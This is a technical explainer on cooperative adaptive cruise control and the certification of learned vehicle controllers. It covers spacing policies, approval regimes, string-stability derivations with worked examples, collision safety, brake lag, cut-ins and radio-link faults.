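# Cooperative adaptive cruise control as a case study in certifying learned controllers

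## What cooperative adaptive cruise control is, and what it means to certify it

Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) is a driver-assistance system that controls a vehicle's speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead, using onboard sensors and radio messages from other vehicles or the roadside. It extends adaptive cruise control (ACC), which carmakers have sold since the 1990s and which uses sensors alone. ACC holds the speed the driver has set, or a chosen gap when following a slower vehicle. In both systems, software works the throttle and brakes while the driver steers, watches the road and stays responsible. Platooning goes further by having a group of vehicles drive at short gaps as a coordinated unit, with procedures for joining and leaving.

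Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) is a narrow task in which the controller takes a handful of measurements and outputs one number, an acceleration. The physics and the consequences of control errors are well understood. This makes CACC a convenient case for studying what it takes to certify a controller that engineers have trained instead of writing by hand.

### One braking event in three systems

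Four cars are travelling in one lane at motorway speed. The driver of the first brakes gently, at 0.1 g, slowing the car by about one metre per second every second.

Suppose the other three cars have ordinary ACC. The second car's radar measures the distance to the first and how fast that distance is closing. It cannot measure the first car's braking, so the software estimates it from changes in the closing speed, and the estimate is noisy and late. *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Shladover, Nowakowski and colleagues, 2014), a report from the California PATH programme at Berkeley, uses a total delay of 1.5 seconds for sensing, processing and braking in a high-performance car. In that time the gap shrinks by only a metre or so, which is harmless. But the third car's radar measures only the second car, so its 1.5-second delay starts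 when the second car begins to slow, and the fourth car responds 4.5 seconds after the first one braked. Each follower also tends to brake harder than the car in front, to regain the distance it lost during the delay. According to the report, PATH's work with ACC cars showed that braking of 0.1 g at the front can easily become 0.3 g by the fourth car. This string of cars lacks string stability, the property that disturbances do not grow from one vehicle to the next.

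With CACC, the first car transmits its acceleration command by radio. The second car receives it within one update interval, 100 milliseconds, and can begin to brake before the first car's speed has measurably changed. Engineers call the part of the control signal that comes from this message feed-forward. The radar still supplies feedback, which corrects any remaining error in the gap. If each car sends messages only to the one behind it, every link adds one update interval, so the information takes roughly 0.3 seconds to reach the fourth car, whose brakes then take more time to act.

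CACC designs differ in which cars' messages they use. PATH's controller for a group of Infiniti M56 cars used speed data from both the car directly ahead and the first car in the string. Jeroen Ploeg, at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Eindhoven University of Technology, designed a controller that relied mainly on the commanded acceleration of the car directly ahead.

In a tightly coupled platoon, the first vehicle's message goes straight to every follower, and all of them brake almost together. Passengers feel as if the vehicles were mechanically linked. The group needs a designated leader, and every member has to receive that leader's data. Shladover and colleagues therefore reserve the word "platoon" for this arrangement and call an ordinary run of CACC cars a "CACC string". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) makes a similar distinction by leaving platooning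 out of the scope of its CACC standard, ISO 20035 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2019). Other writers use the terms less strictly. The Californian truck study *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) For Partially Automated Truck Platooning* uses both in its title, for a system in which drivers still steer and only speed control is automatic.

### How far behind, and why closer

Every system of this kind needs a spacing policy, the rule that fixes the desired distance. *Multi-Objective H∞ Control for String Stability of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2021) builds it from a constant part and a part that depends on speed:

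desired distance = r + h · v

Here r is a fixed distance in metres, v is the follower's own speed, and h is the time gap in seconds. If h is zero, the policy is constant-distance, and the vehicles stay, say, six metres apart at any speed. If h is positive, the policy is constant-time-gap. A time gap of 0.6 seconds adds 18 metres to r at 108 km/h and 9 metres at 54 km/h. Without r, the cars would almost touch as they stopped. The time gap runs from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper. Much of the literature calls it "headway", which properly runs from front bumper to front bumper and so includes the length of the leading vehicle.

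Most CACC systems use a constant time gap, because it makes string stability easier to achieve. Constant-distance spacing fits more vehicles onto the road, but Shladover and colleagues hold that it can be stable only if the followers receive data from the first vehicle in the group. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) tried it without that data in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*. They fitted production cars with a controller for pulling away from traffic lights and held gaps of less than three metres while moving, using messages only from the car directly ahead. They accepted that disturbances would grow from car to car, and limited the number of cars in the group instead. Each car passes back a count of the cars in front of it, and a car whose count exceeds the limit switches to a constant time gap, which splits the group.

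The main reason to want short gaps is that they increase road capacity. Shladover and colleagues give an average time gap of about 1.4 seconds for manual driving and say CACC could allow about 0.6 seconds. For five-metre cars at a steady 108 km/h, those gaps work out to roughly 2,300 and 4,700 vehicles per lane per hour. In the traffic simulations they cite, where speeds vary, capacity rises from 2,000 to almost 4,000, and only if every vehicle has CACC. ACC without radio had little effect on capacity even when most cars had it. Drivers seem willing to follow this closely. Members of the public who tried PATH's system already spent 35 per cent of their manual following time at gaps between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds.

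The case for fuel savings is weaker. Short gaps reduce air resistance, but all the savings that Shladover and colleagues could cite came from driving at a constant distance. As of 2014, nobody had demonstrated savings at the constant time gaps that a production CACC would probably use. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) still records criticism that platooning's savings in realistic driving may be too small to justify deployment. Smoother traffic, the remaining benefit, would save some fuel because cars that brake less also accelerate less. But these aims can conflict, because a system tuned to hold a very tight gap has to copy every speed change ahead, which wastes fuel in unsteady traffic.

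### What a controller is, and where learning can enter

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands, many times a second. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for ACC. An upper-level controller takes the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's own speed and the driver's set speed, and produces a desired acceleration. A lower-level controller turns that into throttle and brake. The upper level is often a PID controller, which responds to the present error, to the error accumulated so far and to the rate at which the error is changing, each multiplied by a number (a gain) that an engineer has chosen. A simple CACC law can look like this:

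acceleration command = k₁ · (gap error) + k₂ · (rate of change of gap error) + F · (leader's transmitted acceleration)

The first two terms are feedback and the last is feed-forward. Because there are so few numbers, an engineer with a model of the car can work out on paper how the system will respond to a given disturbance.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation. It is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, none of which individually has a meaning an inspector could check. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to raise a score defined by its designers.

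A controller can be only partly learned, and which part is learned matters a good deal for certification. The learned part can be perception, with a network estimating distance and speed from camera images, as some production cars already do. The control law may still be a hand-written formula, but it will use the network's distance estimate even when that estimate is wrong.

Learning can also be used for prediction. Massow and colleagues built a model predictive controller, which repeatedly forecasts the next stretch of motion and picks the best command for that forecast. They used a simple physical model, but a learned model could replace it.

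A learned network can serve as the control law itself and output the acceleration. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites reinforcement-learning designs for both ACC and CACC. In an adaptive scheme such as the one in *An Adaptive Longitudinal Platooning Design Based On Concurrent Learning* (2026), the control law keeps adjusting its parameters while the vehicle drives. Such a controller is harder to certify, because the version on the road a year later will differ slightly from the one that passed the test.

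The most modest option is to let a learned program choose the target speed or time gap and leave the following to an ordinary ACC. This would fit ISO's standard, in which one of the two types of CACC receives a recommended speed and gap from the roadside. A trained program could compute those recommendations as well as a traffic engineer's formula could. A poor recommendation might still cause a jam, but the car's ACC would keep measuring the gap and braking, within limits its maker had already set.

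### Four things called certification

ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue these certificates. People discussing vehicles use the word more loosely, for at least four different arrangements, only some of which involve an independent body.

The loosest form of certification is conformity to a voluntary standard. ISO 20035 contains performance requirements and test procedures for CACC. A manufacturer can run those tests in-house or pay an outside laboratory to run them. It can also ignore the standard, unless a law or contract makes it binding.

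Type approval is a legal permission. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant technical requirements, often based on tests by a laboratory it has designated. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it produces, declaring that the vehicle matches the approved type.

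The United States has no such step before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says it "does not approve or certify vehicles or items of equipment". Manufacturers certify their own products against the federal safety standards, and the agency tests some of them for compliance. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* argues that this system costs less than type approval and brings new safety technology to market sooner. Its weakness is that when no federal standard covers a function, the manufacturer has nothing to certify that function against, although it must still keep its vehicles free of safety-related defects.

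BSI's *Safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. A safety case does not itself authorise a system, but regulators can require one for approval. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The law firm Sidley Austin's analysis of the draft that spring, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), focuses on the safety case and contrasts it with the American standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A safety case is useful for learned systems because it can address hazards that have no agreed pass threshold, but it also leaves much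 more to the reviewer's judgement. This has limited practical relevance to CACC, because the new framework does not cover assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and CACC as ISO defines it operates under the driver's supervision.

### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

All four arrangements depend on the distinction engineers draw between verification and validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification is the right one.

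A specification might require a car to return to its set gap after a disturbance, behind a leader driving at a steady speed. This property is called local stability, and a test team could verify it with two cars on an empty track. Every ACC car in the four-car string could pass, and the fourth could still brake three times as hard as the first. More tests of this kind would never reveal the problem, because the specification doesn't cover a third or fourth car.

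Training adds a second place for this mistake. The score used in reinforcement learning acts as a specification, even if its designers don't think of it as one, and a network trained alone behind a recorded leader is not penalised for what it does to the traffic behind it. Simulation can also hide a controller's faults. EU law recognises virtual testing, in which a computer simulation replaces a physical vehicle in showing that a requirement is met. If engineers train and test a controller in the same simulator, any error in the simulator's model of brakes or radio delay will be present both times, so the test will overstate how well the controller performs.

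A specification for CACC has to settle two questions. The first is whether a string of these vehicles damps a disturbance or amplifies it. Testing a single car can't settle this, because the result also depends on how many other vehicles there are, how quickly their brakes respond and what gaps they keep. The second is what happens when the radio link fails. A car following at 0.6 seconds then loses the leader's acceleration signal, which justified driving so close, and has to fall back on radar at a gap chosen for a system with more information. It can open the gap, which means slowing down in front of the cars behind, or return speed control to a driver who may not be expecting it.

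## String stability: definition, proof and limits

Whether a string of cars damps a disturbance depends partly on how engineers measure it. They can compare the whole disturbance from car to car or only its peak, and can allow a little growth along the string or none. The literature calls all of these criteria "string stability". *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (Li, Darbha and Zhou, 2026) traces the idea to work by Chu in 1974 and its formal treatment to Swaroop Darbha's research within the PATH programme in the 1990s. Definitions have multiplied since, and a car can meet one but fail another.

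### Two kinds of stability

Suppose a line of cars is cruising at one steady speed, each at its set gap, and the first car then varies its speed. Call a car's departure from the steady speed its deviation. Under the usual strict definition, the string is string stable if no follower's deviation is larger than that of the car ahead, whatever the first car does. *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (Wijnbergen, de Haan and Lefeber, 2025) measures the size of a deviation by squaring it and adding up the squares over time, which engineers call its energy, or L2. Both long, mild slowdowns and short, sharp ones add to this total.

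*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) describes string stability as a stricter condition than local stability, which requires only that a single follower settle behind a steady leader. A locally stable car's speed may still fluctuate more than its leader's did before it settles, and the next car then has to respond to that larger fluctuation.

A string-unstable line of cars is still stable in the ordinary sense. Stüdli, Seron and Middleton (2017), in *Network Systems and String Stability*, simulate such lines with 5 to 100 vehicles. The last vehicle settles in every case, but its peak response is higher in longer strings. They distinguish this from "eventual instability", in which a string beyond some length never settles.

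All of this concerns speed and spacing, but steering errors can also pass from car to car when each vehicle follows the path of the one ahead. Li and colleagues define string stability separately for these errors, comparing vehicles at the same point on the road instead of at the same moment. A string that passes the speed test could fail the steering test.

### Deriving the test

The simplest useful case is an ACC car without radio. Its controller sets

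acceleration = k₁ · (spacing − L − T · v) + k₂ · (leader's speed − v)

The spacing is the distance between the two cars' rear bumpers, L is the follower's length, v is its speed and T is the time gap, written h in the previous section. The gains k₁ and k₂ determine how hard the car corrects errors in the gap and differences in speed, respectively. Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026), in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*, describe this law as very common and highly studied. Their version also includes a standstill distance between stopped cars, which is zero here.

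Let the leader's speed deviate from the steady speed by u, the follower's by y, and the spacing by d. The constants cancel, which leaves two equations (a prime marks the rate of change):

d′ = u − y

y′ = k₁ · (d − T · y) + k₂ · (u − y)

The Laplace transform turns "take the rate of change" into "multiply by s", so the first equation becomes d = (u − y)/s. Putting that into the second and multiplying through by s gives

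s² · y = k₁ · (u − y) − k₁T · s · y + k₂ · s · (u − y)

Collecting the terms in y on one side and those in u on the other gives the transfer function, the ratio of the follower's speed deviation to the leader's:

G(s) = y/u = (k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₂ + k₁T)s + k₁)

In *A Review of Automatic Vehicle Following Systems*, Vegamoor, Darbha and Rajagopal (2019) arrive at the same expression for spacing errors, so one test covers both when the cars are identical.

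Local stability depends only on the denominator. The follower settles if both roots of the denominator have negative real parts, and with positive gains they always do. This car is locally stable at any time gap, whether 3 seconds, 1 second or zero.

String stability depends on the size of G. Any speed disturbance is a sum of sine waves, and a sine wave of frequency ω in the leader's speed produces one of the same frequency in the follower's, multiplied by |G(jω)|, the gain at that frequency (j is the square root of −1). Its square is

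|G|² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁T)²ω²)

The gain is at most 1 when the numerator is no larger than the denominator. Expanding the brackets, cancelling what appears on both sides and dividing by ω² leaves

ω² + k₁²T² + 2k₁k₂T − 2k₁ ≥ 0

The left-hand side is smallest as ω approaches zero. The inequality therefore holds at every frequency exactly when it holds without the ω² term, and dividing by k₁ gives the test:

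k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

Theodosis and colleagues state that the same condition is both necessary and sufficient for string stability measured by energy. Keeping a constant distance means setting T = 0, which makes the left-hand side zero, so this controller would then amplify some disturbances whatever its gains.

### A worked example

With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.3, the car responds gently and the condition becomes 0.1T² + 0.6T ≥ 2. The smallest time gap that satisfies it is 2.39 seconds, which is a following distance of 72 metres at 108 km/h.

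If the driver sets the gap to 1.2 seconds, the gain peaks at about 1.13, for a speed oscillation that repeats every 29 seconds. Each follower amplifies the oscillation by 13 per cent, so it grows over seven followers by a factor of 1.13 to the seventh power, or about 2.4. If the first car's speed varies by 1 metre per second either way, the seventh follower's varies by 2.4, even though all eight cars are locally stable.

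At 1.2 seconds this car amplifies every oscillation with a period longer than about 19 seconds and damps every faster one. If the test driver varied the lead car's speed on a ten-second cycle, the follower would roughly halve the disturbance and appear to pass. A valid track test therefore has to include slow disturbances, which require a long track and more time.

The result also depends on the time gap the driver selects. The same car with the same software passes at 2.5 seconds and fails at 1.2, so a pass at the longest setting is not evidence that the car will pass at the shortest. The manufacturer could make the 1.2-second setting pass by raising k₂ to about 0.78, but the car would then react more sharply to every change in its leader's speed.

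### Energy, peaks and bounds

A gain of at most 1 at every frequency guarantees that the energy of a disturbance doesn't grow, but its peak can grow even while its energy falls. Vegamoor and colleagues point out that avoiding collisions depends on the peak rather than the energy, because cars collide when the largest spacing error exceeds the room available.

The peak measure, L-infinity, needs a different test. It uses the impulse response, which is the follower's speed over time after a momentary kick to the leader's speed. The largest factor by which the follower can amplify a peak equals the total area between this curve and zero, counting any area below zero as positive. For the ACC law above, the signed area, which subtracts the parts below zero, is always 1 because the follower eventually matches any lasting change in the leader's speed. The peak factor is therefore 1 if the curve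 never goes below zero, and more than 1 if it does.

With the example's gains, the curve stays above zero when the response does not oscillate. This requires (k₁T + k₂)² ≥ 4k₁, or a time gap of at least 3.32 seconds. At 2.5 seconds the car passes the energy test but fails the peak test, though only slightly. If the leader suddenly slowed by 10 metres per second, the follower would slow by 10.17 before recovering, and the worst possible pattern of speed changes would raise the peak by about 3 per cent. A strict pass/fail rule would still count this as a failure.

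Theodosis and colleagues present that inequality as sufficient to prevent amplified peaks in general, but it isn't. The values k₁ = 0.01, k₂ = 0.5 and T = 1 second satisfy it but fail the energy test, and a linear follower that amplifies energy must also amplify some peaks. Preventing this also requires k₁/k₂ to be no smaller than the slower of the two rates at which the response dies away. The example's gains meet this condition.

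Energy and peaks can behave much more differently from each other when the vehicles are not identical. Stüdli and colleagues reproduce an example in which one parameter halves from each vehicle to the next. The peak grows as the string gets longer, but the energy stays bounded because later vehicles settle so fast.

Energy and peak are two members of a family. For any number p from 1 upwards, the Lp size of a deviation comes from raising it to the power p, adding it up over time and taking the p-th root. With p = 2 this is the energy measure, up to a square root, and as p grows it approaches the peak. *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018) credits the first Lp definition to Swaroop and Hedrick in 1996, for strings with no outside disturbance. Jeroen Ploeg, whose CACC design appeared in the previous section, published a more general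 one with colleagues in 2014:

size of any car's deviation ≤ α(size of the first car's input) + β(size of the starting errors)

Here α and β are increasing functions that start at zero, and they must be the same for every car and for strings of every length. The definition doesn't require linear dynamics or a transfer function, so it can be used for controllers that have neither.

The inequality allows some growth. If α doubles its input, a car's deviation may reach twice the first car's input, and this limit is the same for the fifth car as for the five-hundredth. Ploeg and colleagues therefore add a strict version, under which no car's deviation may exceed that of the car ahead. The weaker version is still a meaningful requirement because its limits can't depend on the platoon's length. *Stochastic Lp string stability analysis in predecessor-following platoons under packet losses* (2024)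 treats a bound whose constants change with the number of vehicles as only a first step towards string stability. In *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017), Besselink and Johansson extend the idea to disturbances that affect every vehicle, and note that fixed bounds let vehicles join or leave without invalidating the result. Stüdli and colleagues list a more permissive version, "harmonic" string stability, which allows unlimited growth as long as it is slower than exponential.

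These versions require different kinds of evidence. A laboratory can check the strict version by testing two cars at a time, because if every follower meets it behind any leader, the whole string does too. Testing a convoy cannot establish a bound that holds for every length, because a longer convoy is always possible. Establishing that bound requires a mathematical argument about a model and evidence that the model matches the vehicle.

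Where the disturbance enters also matters. Stüdli and colleagues simulate vehicles that respond to the car behind as well as the car ahead. When they disturb the first vehicle, the last vehicle's peak doesn't grow with the length of the string, but when they disturb the last vehicle, the first vehicle's peak does grow. This design would therefore pass a test that disturbs only the first vehicle.

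### A string-stable platoon that crashes

*Nonlinear Adaptive Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2020) states that string stability does not guarantee collision avoidance. For instance, the example controller passes the energy test with a time gap of 2.5 seconds but can still fail to prevent a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 75 metres apart, when the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it stops. According to the equations above, the follower brakes smoothly, never harder than 5.1 metres per second squared, and hits the leader 8.8 seconds after the braking began, still moving at 2.8 metres per second.

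A standstill distance of 4 metres would have prevented this collision, with less than half a metre to spare. But the standstill distance is a constant, and the constants cancelled in the first step of the derivation. A car with a standstill distance of 4 metres and a car with none therefore have the same transfer function and get identical results in any string-stability test, even though the car with none crashes. The test compares the follower's motion with the leader's and does not measure the distance between them.

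The older definition of string stability that Vegamoor and colleagues take from Chu and Darbha can, in principle, rule out collisions. It says that for any limit on spacing errors, there is a tolerance for starting errors, independent of string length, that keeps every car within the limit. If the limit is smaller than the gap between cars, no cars collide. However, Vegamoor and colleagues note that the starting errors may then have to be very small.

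External positivity gives a firmer guarantee. A system is externally positive if an input that is never negative always produces an output that is never negative. *Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance* (Pandey, Basu Roy and Baldi, 2025) takes the leader's speed as the input and the spacing beyond the standstill distance as the output. Cars on a motorway don't drive backwards, so the input is never negative, and external positivity then ensures that the spacing never falls below the standstill distance. The property requires an impulse response from speed to spacing that is never negative, the same kind of condition as in the peak test. *Collision Avoidance in Longitudinal Platooning* (Liu, Baldi and Hirche) extended the approach from ACC to CACC.

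For the ACC law in the example, Theodosis and colleagues prove that cars which start far enough apart never collide if k₂T ≥ 1. With k₂ = 0.3, T must be at least 3.33 seconds to meet this condition. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter property, overdamped string stability, in which disturbances die away without oscillation, and their condition reduces to the same inequality.

| Property | Condition on the ACC law | Smallest time gap, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.3 |
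|---|---|---|
| Local stability | k₁ and k₂ positive | none |
| Energy never grows | k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2 | 2.39 s |
| Peak never grows | (k₁T + k₂)² ≥ 4k₁, and k₁/k₂ large enough | 3.32 s |
| No collision from a safe start (sufficient) | k₂T ≥ 1 | 3.33 s |

The stricter properties require long time gaps in the table because the gains are fixed. If the designer instead fixes the time gap at 1.2 seconds and adjusts k₂, the energy test requires a k₂ of about 0.77 and the collision condition about 0.83. These are small adjustments, at least in theory and with perfect brakes.

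Several groups treat collision safety as a separate requirement from string stability. Bekiaris-Liberis, Roncoli and Papageorgiou (2018), in *Predictor-Based Adaptive Cruise Control Design*, list string stability and a non-negative impulse response as separate items among four standard specifications for ACC. Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, derive safety charts, which show the gains that keep a car safe, just as stability charts show the gains that keep it stable. A designer can then look for gains that satisfy both. Berger and Besselink (2024), in *String stability and guaranteed safety via funnel cruise control for vehicle platoons*, design one controller that guarantees both properties and simulate it in two extreme scenarios. An approval test would likewise need separate criteria for string stability and collision safety, and the safety criterion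 would need to include the standstill distance.

### Mixed traffic

The transfer function above contains only the follower's own gains and time gap. In a string of different cars with controllers of this type, the cars' transfer function magnitudes multiply at each frequency. If every car passes the energy test, any mixture of them damps speed disturbances, which is a strong reason to test each type of car separately.

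Because the factors multiply, a test of a mixed convoy can also miss a car that amplifies disturbances. At its worst frequency, the 1.2-second follower multiplies a disturbance by 1.13. A follower with the same gains set to 3.33 seconds multiplies it by 0.81 at that frequency. Together they multiply it by 0.92, so a tester who compared only the first and last cars would record a pass.

Spacing errors can grow along a line of cars even when speed disturbances don't, because a car with a longer time gap must adjust its distance more for the same change in speed. Theodosis and colleagues find that the bound on spacing deviations scales with the ratio of the follower's time gap to its leader's, so a car set to 2 seconds behind a car set to 1 second can have twice its leader's deviation. Vegamoor and colleagues report that string stability is assured if the time gaps decrease from front to back,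 and that preliminary results show the worst amplification when they increase. Cars on a motorway aren't arranged by gap setting, so a rule for mixed traffic has to specify whether it limits speed disturbances or spacing errors. The same line of cars may meet one limit but not the other.

Cars also differ in properties that aren't programmed into their controllers, such as the engine's efficiency and response time. Pandey and colleagues have each controller adapt until its car behaves like a standard reference car. They explain that in earlier designs of this kind, the reference platoon was collision-free from the start, but the real cars came to resemble it only over time and could collide in the meantime. Their own design keeps the mismatch between real and reference cars within a chosen bound throughout, and they use that bound to calculate a minimum standstill distance. An approval authority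 would want that number, because the proof applies only to cars that keep at least that distance.

### Slow brakes

The derivation assumed that a car accelerates or brakes the instant its controller commands it to. Then a designer could pass the energy test at any time gap above zero by making k₂ large enough. Real brakes and engines take time to build up force, so the time gap has a minimum. Vegamoor and colleagues model the delay as a lag with time constant τ and give the minimum as 2τ, at or above which suitable gains exist. If the lag can reach half a second, the time gap must be at least 1 second, or somewhat less if the leader transmits its acceleration by radio.

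A car with k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 1.5 and a time gap of 0.7 seconds passes the string-stability test if its brakes respond instantly. With a braking lag of half a second, it amplifies its worst frequency by nearly 8 per cent, and seven such followers would amplify it by about 70 per cent. The same lag doesn't change the 2.39-second threshold of the gentle car from the worked example, because that car is weakest at low frequencies, where a short lag has little effect. The designs that depend on fast brakes are those with short gaps and strong gains, which could also increase road capacity.

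A pure delay, in which nothing happens for a fixed time, is harder to design around. Wijnbergen and colleagues show that holding the usual constant time gap perfectly would require the follower to know its leader's future acceleration. The leader could predict that acceleration and transmit it, but the message takes time too, and if the leader's own delay is shorter than the follower's, the prediction can't reach far enough ahead. They note that delays have often prevented string stability in practice. They redefine the desired distance in terms of the follower's own predicted motion, which the follower can calculate. Bekiaris-Liberis and colleagues keep the constant time gap as the nominal target and use a predictor to compensate for the delay. They prove that this preserves both string stability and the non-negative impulse response.

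A pass therefore applies to a car with a particular lag. If the test car's brakes respond in 0.2 seconds but the slowest cars of that type take 0.5, the result may not hold for the slower cars. So the analysis has to use the largest lag the manufacturer will allow in service.

### Cut-ins and hard braking

When a car cuts in, the follower suddenly has a new leader and a gap that is much too short, even though no car ahead has changed speed. This is a different kind of disturbance from those considered so far.

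Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 metres per second with its 2.5-second gap, and another car merges 35 metres ahead at the same speed. The gap is now 40 metres short of the set 75, so the controller immediately commands braking of 0.1 × 40 = 4 metres per second squared. String stability limits how much this sharp slowdown grows as it passes to the cars behind, but not how large it is at first, because the transfer function assumes that every car starts at its set gap.

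Ploeg and colleagues' definition does include starting errors, through the term β, but β may be too large to be reassuring. Theodosis and colleagues also design a nonlinear controller, but their proof that its cars never collide applies only if each starts with a clear distance greater than its time gap times its speed. A merging car breaks that condition if it leaves 35 metres where the time gap requires 75. Many such starts would still end safely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and the paper's string-stability estimates assume the same safe start. Korbmacher and colleagues note that cut-ins have made it difficult even to hold test platoons together on public roads. An approval test would need separate cut-in scenarios that specify the merging distance and speed difference, and limit how hard the follower may brake and how close it may come to the merging car.

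The linear equations also fail under hard braking. They assume that doubling the disturbance doubles the response, but a car whose brakes can deliver 5 metres per second squared can't follow a command for 8. Vegamoor and colleagues say that string-stability guarantees no longer hold once the commanded braking exceeds what some vehicle in the string can do. In an emergency stop, the order of the cars' braking abilities matters more than the transfer function, and a heavily loaded van behind a sports car is at risk of hitting it whatever its controller's gains. Small disturbances can also grow until cars reach their braking limits. Twenty of the 1.2-second followers would multiply a 1 metre per second oscillation by 12 if the formula still applied, but some of the cars would be braking as hard as they could well before that point.

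For nonlinear controllers, amplification can depend on the speed and on the size of the disturbance, so passing a test at 100 km/h with gentle braking is evidence only about similar conditions. Proof can cover a wider range. The nonlinear controller of Theodosis and colleagues limits how strongly it reacts to a large gap error and reduces that reaction to zero near standstill and near the speed limit. They prove Lp string stability for it without approximating it by a linear controller. The proof depends on the controller's structure, in which each car's gap error follows an equation that doesn't involve the gap error of the car ahead. Adding brake lag removes that independence, and exact safety guarantees then need extra conditions. A neural network usually has no such structure, so proofs for learned controllers rely on other tools.

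## Losing the radio link: delay, outage and fallback

With gains k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.3, the ACC car from the previous section needs a time gap of 2.39 seconds to be string stable. It can follow at a quarter of that gap only while radio messages keep arriving.

### What the message contributes

Suppose the follower receives its leader's acceleration by radio and immediately applies a fraction f of it:

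acceleration = k₁ · (spacing − L − T · v) + k₂ · (leader's speed − v) + f · (leader's acceleration)

If the message takes no time to arrive, the transfer function gains one term in its numerator:

G(s) = (f s² + k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₂ + k₁T)s + k₁)

Requiring a gain of at most 1 at every frequency, and simplifying as before, gives

(1 − f²)ω² + k₁²T² + 2k₁k₂T − 2k₁(1 − f) ≥ 0

For f between 0 and 1, the slowest oscillations are again the hardest to damp, so the test becomes

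k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2(1 − f)

With f = 0.8, the minimum time gap is 0.61 seconds, or 15 metres at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), compared with 60 metres without radio. Other controllers show a similar contrast. *Platoon Stability and Safety Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2017) calculates minimum time gaps of 0.28 seconds with radio and 2.10 seconds without.

When the link fails, f drops to zero while the time gap is still about 0.6 seconds. The gain per vehicle then peaks at 1.28, for an oscillation with a 25-second period. Seven followers would multiply that oscillation by 5.7, compared with 2.4 for the same cars at a time gap of 1.2 seconds. The string becomes unstable at once, but such a slow oscillation takes a while to grow. Hard braking by the leader can cause a collision much sooner.

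### Four faults

A radio link can fail in four ways, which differ in how quickly the follower can detect them. The times below assume ten messages a second.

| Fault | Means of detection | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Late message | Time stamp compared with the car's own clock | On arrival |
| Single lost packet | No message when one is due | About 0.1 s |
| Lasting outage | Several messages missing in a row | 0.3 to 0.5 s, depending on the threshold |
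| False message | Comparison with radar | A fraction of a second for a large error, seconds for a small one |

The following car can't distinguish a late message from a lost one until the late one arrives, or a single lost message from the start of an outage. Its controller therefore has to respond sensibly before the car has identified the fault.

### Late messages

A radio delay of θ seconds changes the term f s² in the transfer function to f s² e^(−θs). *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) analyses this control law with a brake lag added. In the example, at the minimum gap of 0.61 seconds, if the brakes respond instantly, the message can be up to 0.67 seconds late before the car amplifies any oscillation. A brake lag of 0.2 seconds reduces this allowance to 0.42 seconds, and a lag of 0.5 seconds reduces it to zero. An approval test that checked radio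 delay and brake lag against separate limits could therefore pass a car that amplifies oscillations when both are near their limits.

The allowance also depends on f. A follower with instant brakes that copied all of its leader's acceleration (f = 1) would amplify some fast oscillations no matter how short the delay, which is one reason to copy only part of the acceleration.

Dutta, Abolfazli and Charalambous (2025), in *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning*, use a controller that can take messages from several cars ahead. Their smallest time gap is

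h = 2(τ + Δ) / (2rk + 1)

where τ is the brake lag, Δ the radio delay, r the number of cars sending messages and k the gain on acceleration differences. With τ = 0.5, Δ = 0.1, r = 1 and k = 1, this gives 0.4 seconds. Listening to more cars seems to allow ever shorter gaps, but the proof also requires τ to exceed 2rkΔ. Combining the two conditions shows that h must always be more than 2Δ, however many cars send messages. More senders can also make the radio worse. In tests with small laboratory robots, Dutta and colleagues found that losses and delays increased once the platoon had more than three vehicles.

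Massow and colleagues derive a lower limit on the following gap by imagining a follower that copies its leader's acceleration exactly, one radio delay later. The gap then needs to be little more than speed times delay, or 2.5 metres at 25 metres per second with a delay of 0.1 seconds. The smallest time gap they found demonstrated with a mixed group of real vehicles is 0.3 seconds, or 7.5 metres at the same speed.

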